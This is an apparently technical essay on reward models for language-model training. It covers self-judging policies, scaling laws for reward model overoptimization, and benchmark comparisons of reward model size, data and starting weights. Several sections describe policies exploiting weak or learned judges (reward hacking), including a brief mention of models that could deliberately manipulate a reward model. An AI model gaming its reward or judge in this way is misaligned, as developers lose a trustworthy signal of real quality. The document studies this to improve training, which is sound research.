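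Moonshot's developers include preference data in supervised fine-tuning so that the model can judge answers to some extent before reinforcement learning starts. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and compares them in pairs against written criteria, or rubrics. Some rubrics state general values for the assistant, some are meant to prevent exploitation, and people write others for particular kinds of request. The developers also keep training the judge on the policy's latest answers to tasks where success can be checked.

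Without the last part, the model would only be grading its own answers. A frozen reward model is trained on older answers and may become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from them. Kimi's launch post says the updates let the critic keep improving its accuracy on the latest policy. Moonshot argues that practice at recognizing a correct proof or a working program also improves the model's judgement of an essay. That is possible, but it assumes transfer between very different skills. A model could become excellent at spotting arithmetic errors and still be poor at judging whether an apology sounds sincere.

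Moonshot does not say whether the policy and the critic share one set of weights throughout or are two copies that diverge. This affects memory use and what effect training the critic has on the policy. In addition to self-judgement, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find factual claims that the given context did not support, and added a check for false claims that an instruction had been followed.

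The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* extends judging with rubrics to coding agents, search agents and other settings, usually in addition to rewards from automatic checks. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to limit exploitation. The older Kimi K2 judged answers to synthetic visual puzzles. Kimi K2.5 was trained from a late Kimi K2 checkpoint, so the two language models are the same size, but Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on text and only Kimi K2.5 can process images. The judge presumably compares the written answer with a known solution without seeing the puzzle. If so, it completely lacks an ability that the policy has, but the reward can still be sound because checking an answer is much easier than solving the puzzle.

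DeepSeek merged the policy and reward model more completely. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* drops scalar reward models, which need a lot of human annotation. Instead, it pairs prompts with rubrics and uses the policy network as a judge that writes out its assessment. Reinforcement learning trains the network both to answer and to judge, so better reasoning can help with both. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and gives better performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it provides no comparative figures alongside these claims.

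Saving memory may be another reason to have a policy of this size judge itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter, a second network of that size would take up 800 gigabytes, enough to fill ten 80-gigabyte chips. A policy that judges itself doesn't need this extra memory, although it still uses compute to write the verdicts.

The judge in this recipe scores specialists, which are separate versions of the model that DeepSeek trained for particular areas. In a later stage, the final model learns to match the output distributions of more than ten specialists on text it has written itself. Errors in self-judgement can reach the final model only through what the specialists have learned.

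When one model is trained jointly to write and judge answers, an update can change its standard of judgment as well as its answers. A frozen reward model avoids this risk. If the jointly trained model becomes more lenient towards a certain style, its rewards for that style go up even though the answers are no better. Keeping the standard stable therefore requires evidence from outside the model. Moonshot uses checkable tasks for this purpose, and DeepSeek uses rubrics and human annotations. Neither recipe makes clear how much outside evidence is enough.

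*SIGMA* (2026), a research recipe in which one model also plays both parts, deals with a narrower problem: what the judge gets to see. Each verdict is a separate call to the model, with the user's prompt and the finished answer but without the reasoning that led to it. One of the two rewards uses a list of criteria, with one call for each criterion and an instruction to ignore everything else about the answer. The reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets, so an answer that meets three out of four gets 0.75. (The other reward applies sections of a Model Spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave.)

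Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents a high score on one from influencing the next, and hiding the policy's reasoning prevents it from influencing the judge. These simple precautions would make sense with any judge, but they cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4 has learned something false, it can write the false claim as a policy and approve it as a judge, and only a rubric, a test or a person who knows better will catch the mistake.

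## How reward model size changes overoptimization

Published recipes almost never vary the reward model's size while holding everything else fixed, but two studies have done so systematically. In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared scalar reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), the source of the 4B judges described earlier, covers judges of up to 14 billion. Larger reward models mostly trained better policies in both studies, though both measured policy quality with a learned gold evaluator.

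### A reward model in place of human labellers

Estimating one win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 human comparisons, and a study of reward model size requires an estimate for each reward model at many points in its policy's training. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a gold evaluator in place of human raters.

Their policy was a 1.2B model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers, the gold evaluator scored them, and the higher-scored answer always counted as preferred. They kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to measure validation loss and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two even smaller models that did little better than chance. They then optimized the policy against each reward model, by PPO or by best-of-n, and had the gold evaluator score the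 answers. To make scores comparable, they shifted them so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The paper's appendix gives an example of best-of-n sampling on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a reward model with only 12 million parameters.

| Answers sampled | Answer the reward model picks | Reward model's score | Gold evaluator's score |
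|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On one prompt, ten samples are enough to find the right answer, but a hundred also include a confident, nonsensical answer about tornadoes that the reward model scores much higher. Gold scores jump around like this on a single prompt, but their average over many prompts rises and then falls as the number of samples grows.

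The design only works if the gold evaluator is better than every reward model under test, which limits how large the reward models can be. Gao and colleagues used a 6B gold evaluator, so they could not have learned much about a 6B reward model. The same constraint applies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses an 8B gold evaluator for 1B and 1.5B reward models but switches to GPT-4.1 Nano for 2.8B and 3B ones because the gold evaluator has to be stronger.

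### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They adopted this measure from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For example, shifting a bell curve twice as far from its starting point quadruples the KL divergence and doubles d.

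For best-of-n, the gold score follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

gold score = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fit α and β separately for each reward model. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, which uses the same letter.

Gao and colleagues did not derive either formula from theory, but tried several shapes and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. They chose the best-of-n law from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes that, but made the law extrapolate substantially worse.

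For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across reward model sizes, so Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value and let only β vary. The value of β fell as the reward model grew.

Their interpretation starts from a simple model in which the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise. Picking high-scoring answers then partly picks lucky noise. If noise and quality vary equally, half of any rise in the score is real:

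expected rise in quality = rise in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Under this formula, more optimization always brings some improvement, even if it is less than predicted, so the formula can explain a lower α than expected but not a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and therefore β, mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as far longer ones. If so, a larger reward model helps mainly because it errs less on unfamiliar answers. The two effects may not be fully separable. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues replied that one kind of noise separates cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

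### Where the gold score peaks

The best possible stopping point is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / 2β, and the gold score there is α² / 4β

(The paper's caption for its predicted maximum scores gives α / 2β, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β e^(α/β − 1)

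Some invented coefficients show how much β matters. In each pair of rows, the second reward model's β is 20% smaller than the first's.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

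With the better reward model, the peak for best-of-n is a quarter higher, but reaching it takes about 1,400 samples instead of about 150. For reinforcement learning, the peak is about a third higher but lies at nearly three times the KL divergence, so the developer has to train for longer to reach it.

The difference between the two reward models matters little if the policy is trained only lightly. At a KL divergence of 4, the two reinforcement learning curves in the table are 0.14 apart. At 20.1, they are 0.67 apart, because the policy trained on the worse reward model is well past its peak. At a KL divergence of 1, log d is zero, so β has no effect. The small gap under light training would fit the earlier suggestion that InstructGPT's policies weren't optimized hard enough for a larger reward model to help.

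In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty couldn't make up for a small reward model. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty worked like early stopping, which can keep a policy from going past its peak gold score but doesn't raise that peak. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

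Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons looks more promising. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each, the law gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, grows with β, so retraining should help small reward models most. For the reward model with a β of 0.50, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a d of about 2.7. Retraining once halfway to that distance would raise the score to 2.30, while switching to the reward model with a β of 0.40 without retraining would raise it only to 1.63 at the same distance. This comparison assumes that α and β stay the same after retraining and that distances from successive stretches of training add up. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail if the stretches become too short, and they did not test it with repeated retraining.

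Larger reward models did not make up for a shortage of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and the larger ones did not pass this threshold substantially earlier. Above it, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. Repeated training on the same data hardly helped. A model that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655. In a footnote to the 2022 version, Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold finding contradicts other internal findings and might be an artefact of the setup. The version they published in 2023 keeps the warning about an artefact but drops the mention of internal findings.

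### A larger policy against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a reward model's errors sooner. They optimized a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same 12M reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. By either measure, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. It also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

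Their tentative explanation follows from the earlier formula for the optimal policy. A larger policy starts from a better distribution because it has learned more from the human demonstrations, but the reward model distorts that distribution by the same factor.

This result rests on two policies that differ in size by only a factor of five, and Gao and colleagues call the evidence "very preliminary" in their announcement of the paper. They also think neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and say their laws may break down for models that can.

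The caveat about contradictory internal findings is a footnote to the sentence about the data threshold, so it does not apply here. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, mistakenly attaches it to the comparison of policy sizes.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests larger policies. It trains Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers in every run. All three reached a similar training reward, and a reference panel of other models scored the larger policies higher. The researchers conclude that exploitation of a weak reward model isn't limited to small policies, but the gap between the training reward and the panel's scores did not widen as the policies grew.

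### Judges of up to 14 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues never used a reward model more than two and a half times the size of its policy. Raychev and colleagues worked with current models on short-story writing, a task that no answer key can score.

The gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. It gives its verdict without reasoning first. It then relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, and Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained on those labels. These judges were then used to train Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

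The training method was online DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that, unlike the standard one, uses a reward model. The policy generated new pairs of stories throughout training, and the judge picked the better story in each. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and pairs were dropped if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories. At the end, they used the gold evaluator to compare the samples with each other and rated them on an Elo scale.

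The table gives the average rating of each run's five best snapshots and the rating of its best one. All the judges are answer-only judges, which usually trained better policies than thinking judges did. The last column is calculated from the operation counts used earlier, which are 10N for a policy of size N and 4R for a judge of size R that reads each story twice.

| Policy | Judge | Average of five best | Highest | Operations per story token (billions) |
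|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,488 | 56 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,549 | 72 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,719 | 96 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,736 | 96 |

(Elo ratings depend on which policies are in the pool. The peak of 961 quoted earlier for a 4B policy with a trained 4B answer-only judge comes from a smaller pool, so the two figures can't be compared.)

The 4B policy kept improving when the judge was larger than the policy. Replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one raised the policy's average score by 163 points, so it should win about 72 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained with the 4B judge. Most of that gain came between 8B and 14B. Thinking judges also improved with size, but less consistently, and the 8B thinking judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14B one (1,488 against 1,437).

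The bottom two rows of the table are the most relevant for anyone with a fixed budget because, by the operation counts, both pairs use 96 billion operations per token. The 8B policy with a 4B judge and the 4B policy with a 14B judge are 15 points apart, which corresponds to the higher-scoring pair winning 52 per cent of comparisons. With one run of each, that difference is too small to show which is better.

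The choice might then depend on memory and the compute needed to run the policy. Under the memory assumptions used earlier, the 8B policy and its small judge need about 152 gigabytes, and the 4B policy and its large judge need about 100. After training, the developer can switch the judge off but has to keep running the policy, and an 8B policy takes twice as many operations per token as a 4B one. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to prefer the small policy with the large judge. This comparison leaves out the one-off cost of training the judge, which is higher for the 14B judge.

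Raychev and colleagues also swapped the policy and judge sizes while keeping the total at 12 billion parameters. With answer-only judges, the 8B policy with a 4B judge beat the 4B policy with an 8B judge, 1,645 to 1,513. With thinking judges, the 4B policy with an 8B judge won, 1,488 to 1,402. The first comparison is slightly unfair because the 8B policy used a third more compute. Comparing compute in the second would probably require knowing how long the judges' reasoning was.

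The researchers fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type. For answer-only judges, each doubling of policy size was associated with 176 more points and each doubling of judge size with 136 more. For thinking judges, the figures were 119 and 116 respectively. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation, but this is less impressive given that it has six coefficients for 16 data points.

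Taken at face value, the answer-only figures imply a way to divide compute between the judge and the policy. If every doubling of a component adds a fixed number of points, the best split gives each component compute in proportion to its points per doubling. The judge would then get 44 per cent of the operations and be about twice the size of the policy.

Raychev and colleagues say that the fit is not a rule for allocating compute. It also does badly on the comparison that matters here. It predicts that the 4B policy with a 14B judge should beat the 8B policy with a 4B judge by about 70 points, but in the actual runs the 4B policy finished 15 points behind. I read the fit as evidence that the best split is probably somewhere in a broad middle range, within which the choice makes little difference.

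Raychev and colleagues found that under 4B thinking judges, larger policies reached their best gold rating earlier, an effect that Gao and colleagues did not see. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. As the 4B policy's gold rating fell from its peak, its rating from its own judge kept rising, so this was overoptimization. Perhaps larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But these peaks are measured in training steps, while those of Gao and colleagues are measured in KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues kept only partly processed KL figures, so it's hard to tell whether the two studies disagree.

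### How far to trust a learned gold evaluator

In the last row of the sponge riddle, the gold evaluator, which defines true quality in that study, scored a wrong answer (the pothole, 0.55) above the right one (the sponge, 0.48). One riddle is weak evidence, but every curve in the paper measures agreement with this evaluator, including agreement with its mistakes.

The evaluator in the story experiments agreed with Reddit's votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, so nobody knows how well it judges stories from a heavily trained policy. Raychev and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the stories from the best snapshot of the 4B policy trained by the 4B answer-only judge shared the same opening line. A judge that only compares two answers to one prompt cannot detect this repetition, though a human reader would notice it after three stories.

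The researchers also used the same evaluator to choose which snapshots to report, which inflates every run's results to some degree, and they ran each combination of sizes only once. They used a different judge in a small follow-up, but only to compare thinking judges with answer-only judges, so no second judge has checked the results on size. Wang notes that the ICLR 2026 conference rejected an earlier version of the paper.

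Some of the apparent robustness of larger reward models could come from their similarity to the gold evaluator. In both studies, the reward models come from the same family as the gold evaluator. A 3B GPT-3 is more like a 6B GPT-3 than a 3M one is, and it might share more of the gold evaluator's quirks.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeats an earlier best-of-n experiment with policies and reward models from the open Pythia family and an unrelated gold evaluator. Over five random seeds, it finds a similar trend, with larger reward models more robust to overoptimization. The decline in gold score showed clearly only when a quarter of the training labels were corrupted, because too few answers could be sampled to see it otherwise. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* scores finished policies with preference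 models of several sizes and finds that the larger ones separate strong policies from weak ones more clearly. That fits the idea that larger models are more robust, though a model that is only more confident would also spread its scores further apart.

The best way to address this worry is to avoid using a learned gold evaluator. Wang used the answer key to a set of school mathematics problems instead, and found that larger reward models were overoptimized less severely within each of three model families. Resemblance between the reward model and the gold evaluator is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, at least in mathematics.

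None of these experiments test whether the labels match what people want. The 2022 paper's first author, posting as leogao on the AI Alignment Forum, wrote that the setup misses any such mismatch, and that the mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective. A larger reward model trained on the same flawed labels would only learn their flaws more accurately.

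## Size, data and starting weights compared on real tasks

Most of the overoptimization experiments measured quality with a learned gold evaluator. Another way to compare reward models is to train the same policy against each of them and test the resulting policies on ordinary benchmarks. Many of these have answer keys or test suites, though benchmarks of open-ended chat usually still need a judge. The comparison shows directly whether a larger reward model leads to a policy that, for example, solves more mathematics problems. But published reward models that differ in size usually also differ in training data and starting weights, which both matter a lot.

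### A larger reward model for the same policy

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained a 9B policy against reward models of 9B and 32B parameters. The models are old, but the comparison mostly isolates the effect of reward model size because both reward models were trained on the same data with almost the same settings. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). The last column is calculated from the earlier operation counts for GRPO, assuming answers of equal length.

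| Reward model | Answers sampled per prompt | Average after PPO | Average after GRPO | Relative compute (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 50.7 | 50.7 | – |
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 1.4 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 4 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 5.7 |

The 32B reward model produces the better policy in every comparison, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 points. A developer with a 9B reward model and spare compute could either sample 16 answers per prompt instead of four or move to the 32B reward model. The two middle rows of the table compare these options, and the larger reward model gives a slightly better policy for about a third of the compute. Doing both improves the policy little further. The table has no error bars, so a half-point difference may be noise, but even if the two policies were equally good, the larger reward model would be the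 better choice because it uses much less compute.

On AlignBench, however, which tests open-ended requests in Chinese, the policy trained with the 9B reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the human preference data. This is plausible because their reward models were trained on right-or-wrong labels for reasoning tasks but on much noisier human preferences for chat. Hou and colleagues did not test the explanation, for example by repeating the comparison with cleaner preference labels.

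*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13B and 70B reward models for training a 13B policy. The researchers trained each size of reward model on two sets of comparisons. The first, UltraFeedback, has about 61,000 pairs of model-written answers labeled by GPT-4. The second, the mix, adds five other datasets to UltraFeedback, for about 260,000 pairs in total. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark scored by a language model, and the last column averages results from 11 benchmarks.

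| Reward model | Comparisons | RewardBench score | Policy on GSM8K | Policy on AlpacaEval 2 | Policy's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 46.0 | – | 56.8 |
| 13B | UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B | Mix | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B | Mix | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the 70B reward model raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, mostly because of a five-point gain in mathematics. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model but add in a footnote that anyone short of compute can use the 13B one and do almost as well. For a general chat model, the 0.6-point gain is small for the amount of computation it requires. By the earlier counts, the larger reward model adds 44 per cent to the operations per answer token if the value model stays at 13B,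 and the total more than triples if the value model also grows to 70B.

A later repeat of the experiment used a newer 8B policy built on Llama 3. Training with an 8B reward model raised the policy's average score from 61.3 to 64.9, and training with a 70B one raised it to 65.8. With the larger reward model, reasoning and truthfulness improved, while factuality and coding each fell by about a point.

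The larger reward models had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar prompts. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on the training questions from GSM8K, both 70B reward models produced large gains, with the best policy rising from 46 to 62 per cent. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with these questions than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. The 70B model trained on UltraFeedback also worked well with a weaker KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Both findings fit Gao and colleagues' idea that larger reward models help mainly because they make fewer errors on answers unlike their training data.

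### Seven reward models on one policy

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of sizes and introduces a kind of reward model called POLAR. POLAR's pretraining uses no human preferences. One language model writes two continuations of a text, and a different language model writes a third. The reward model is trained to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. Dou and colleagues pretrained POLAR on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, using 184 language models and training checkpoints.

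POLAR, the reward model, was then fine-tuned on human rankings of three answers, with the best as the reference. It learned to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst. During reinforcement learning, POLAR receives a reference answer alongside the policy's answer and rewards the policy for matching the reference.

Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO, using POLAR models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and five conventional reward models of up to 72 billion. The comparison is uneven because only POLAR was given reference answers. An ablation on one policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, helps separate the effect of the reference answers from that of POLAR's special pretraining. For each POLAR size, they also trained a version without the pretraining, and another without either the pretraining or the reference answers. The table combines these results with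 the main ones, in order of the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Size | Reads a reference answer | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 56.49 |
| POLAR without pretraining or references | 1.8B | No | 57.60 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 7B | No | 57.82 |
| Skywork-Reward | 8B | No | 57.92 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20B | No | 58.09 |
| Skywork-Reward | 27B | No | 58.34 |
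| POLAR without pretraining | 1.8B | Yes | 59.45 |
| POLAR without pretraining or references | 7B | No | 59.73 |
| WorldPM | 72B | No | 60.49 |
| POLAR without pretraining | 7B | Yes | 60.76 |
| POLAR | 1.8B | Yes | 62.60 |
| POLAR | 7B | Yes | 63.18 |

Among the reward models that read no reference answer, larger models rank higher, with one exception. The exception is the 7B model that Dou and colleagues trained on their own human rankings, which beat conventional models of 20 and 27 billion parameters. The headline comparison, taken alone, suggests that size hardly matters, because a 1.8B reward model beats one 40 times its size.

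The reference answers account for part of POLAR's advantage. With a 7B reward model, the policy gained 3.2 points from conventional training on the team's rankings, another 1.0 from the references and 2.4 from the pretraining. At 1.8B, the corresponding gains were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.2 points, so the smaller reward model benefited more from both the references and the pretraining. The references nearly made up for its smaller size, bringing it within 0.3 points of the 7B model without them. POLAR's scoring always needs a reference, so the ablation could not test how well the pretraining would work alone.

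When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the same policy directly on the reference answers, its average stayed at 56.44, so the gain did not come simply from giving the policy good answers to learn from.

For the other three policies, reward model size predicted policy quality less reliably across families. The 20B InternLM2 reward model trained a worse policy than the 8B Skywork one in all three cases. Within a family, the larger reward model nearly always trained a better policy. The table below shows how much the policy's average changed when the larger reward model in each family replaced the smaller one.

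| Policy | InternLM2-Reward, 7B to 20B | Skywork-Reward, 8B to 27B | POLAR, 1.8B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.36 | +0.22 | +3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.20 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.96 | +0.56 | +1.92 |

Eleven of the 12 changes are positive, but most are under one point, about as much as Ivison and colleagues gained from a reward model five times larger. A larger reward model seems to help when the training recipe stays the same, but a different recipe can easily outweigh that benefit.

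POLAR also requires a lot of compute up front, despite its small size. Pretraining a 7B model on 3.6 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, not counting those used to generate the tokens. Scoring with it instead of a 72B reward model saves about 116 billion operations per answer token, even if the reference answer doubles what it has to read. A policy would therefore have to write more than a trillion tokens during training before the savings exceeded the pretraining compute, ignoring the compute used to train the 72B model. Few developers would reach that point in a single run, but anyone can download the published POLAR models. They would still need a reference answer for each prompt, either written by a person or generated by a strong model.

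### Why larger policies gain less

Hou and colleagues also varied the policy's size while keeping the reward model fixed. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on mathematics, science and programming fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9B policy to 1.9 per cent for a 200B one. They suspect that inaccurate rewards limit how much the larger policies improve.

The gain also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model, which was at least as large as every policy it trained. The 200B policy's smaller gain therefore doesn't show that it had outgrown a smaller reward model. Part of the decline is probably because a stronger policy starts with fewer mistakes to correct. This also fits the two policies that Gao and colleagues compared, where the larger one gained less without exploiting the reward model more.

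The results from Dou and colleagues allow a rough check, because two of their policies were Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Six of the seven reward models gave the 32B policy a smaller gain. With WorldPM, for example, the gain fell from 3.9 points to 2.7. But the 32B policy also had less room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, WorldPM's gain was 8.6 per cent for the small policy and 7.5 per cent for the large one, which is a much smaller difference. (A perfect score may be out of reach on some of the benchmarks, so these shares are only approximate.)

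The seventh reward model, POLAR-7B, raised both policies by about 6.0 points. So a policy more than four times the size of its reward model can gain as much as a smaller policy, at least when the reward model has a reference answer to compare against.

### What better comparisons are worth

Ivison and colleagues also ran PPO with 13B reward models trained on five different preference datasets. The policy's average score ranged from 55.9 with conversations from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on chatbots' answers, to 62.2 with UltraFeedback. Much of Chatbot Arena's lower score came from safety tests, and the dataset was only a third the size of the others. Without Chatbot Arena, the range is still 4.9 points, about eight times the policy's gain from replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one. Each run took its training prompts from the same dataset as its comparisons, so the prompts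 may explain part of the difference.

A dataset's size was a poor predictor of its value. Direct preference optimization on about 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer gave almost the same average performance as on 159,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In the best datasets, each answer's label was the average of its scores on several aspects, such as helpfulness and honesty. On UltraFeedback, these averages worked slightly better than a single overall score for the same answers.

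In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison of data, starting weights and size. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25. They trained their own reward models on two preference datasets. Tulu has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 selected from existing collections.

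| Starting weights | Size | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 8B | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 70B | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70B | – | – | 76.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 7B | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

In the table, "SFT" marks a model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. Going from 8B to 70B adds 2.7 to 4.0 points. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data adds 4.7 points to the 8B Tulu model, and starting that model from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead adds 4.6. An 8B reward model trained on both datasets beats a 70B one trained on the Tulu data alone. The table may slightly understate the effect of size, because each entry is the best of several attempts and the 70B models had fewer attempts.

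The smaller Skywork dataset gives a higher average than the Tulu dataset from every starting point where Malik and colleagues tried both. However, the Tulu data is better for detecting factual errors, while the Skywork data is better for safety and for staying on topic. This probably explains why combining them works so well.

The public results on the same benchmark include an even larger improvement at a fixed size. The original Skywork-Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 73.1. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 84.1 with a base of the same family and size, higher than every 70B and 72B model on the list. The successor's 3B version scores 74.7, within two points of the 70B model that Malik and colleagues trained. These scores call for caution because outside developers' models did suspiciously well on the first RewardBench compared with the newer benchmark, which Malik and colleagues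 read as a sign that developers had tuned their models to the first one. The same could happen with the newer benchmark.

Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. For a training set of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions per question worked better than the reverse, which is useful for developers who collect their own comparisons.

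However, a better benchmark score does not guarantee a better policy. When Ivison and colleagues switched the 13B reward model from UltraFeedback to the mix, its RewardBench score rose by almost 19 points, but the policy's average fell by 0.6. The mix barely improved the 70B reward model's RewardBench score. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the larger model has more capacity to fit noisy data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Hou and colleagues give a similar explanation for AlignBench, but neither team tested it. If they are right, a developer should clean the preference data before moving to a larger reward model.

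### Starting from the policy's own lineage

Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper argued that a reward model should start from the chat model's weights so that it has the same knowledge as the policy. Meta expected a reward model without this knowledge to favour invented facts.

Suppose users ask when various bridges opened, and labelers prefer answers with a correct date. If the policy learned many of these dates in pretraining but the reward model did not, the reward model cannot tell a true date from an invented one. The easiest pattern for it to learn is that answers with a specific date score higher. The policy then earns reward by giving a date for every bridge, even when it never learned the date. If the reward model learned the same dates as the policy in pretraining, it can at least learn to mark down answers that conflict with them.

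InstructGPT's developers found that the reward model's starting weights made little difference, but they tried only a few closely related options. Malik and colleagues tested this with 17 PPO runs. Every run started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO, and used training prompts from the Tulu dataset. The last column gives the average on a different set of benchmarks when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the policy before PPO.

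| Reward model's starting weights | Comparisons | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT or its later RL version | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
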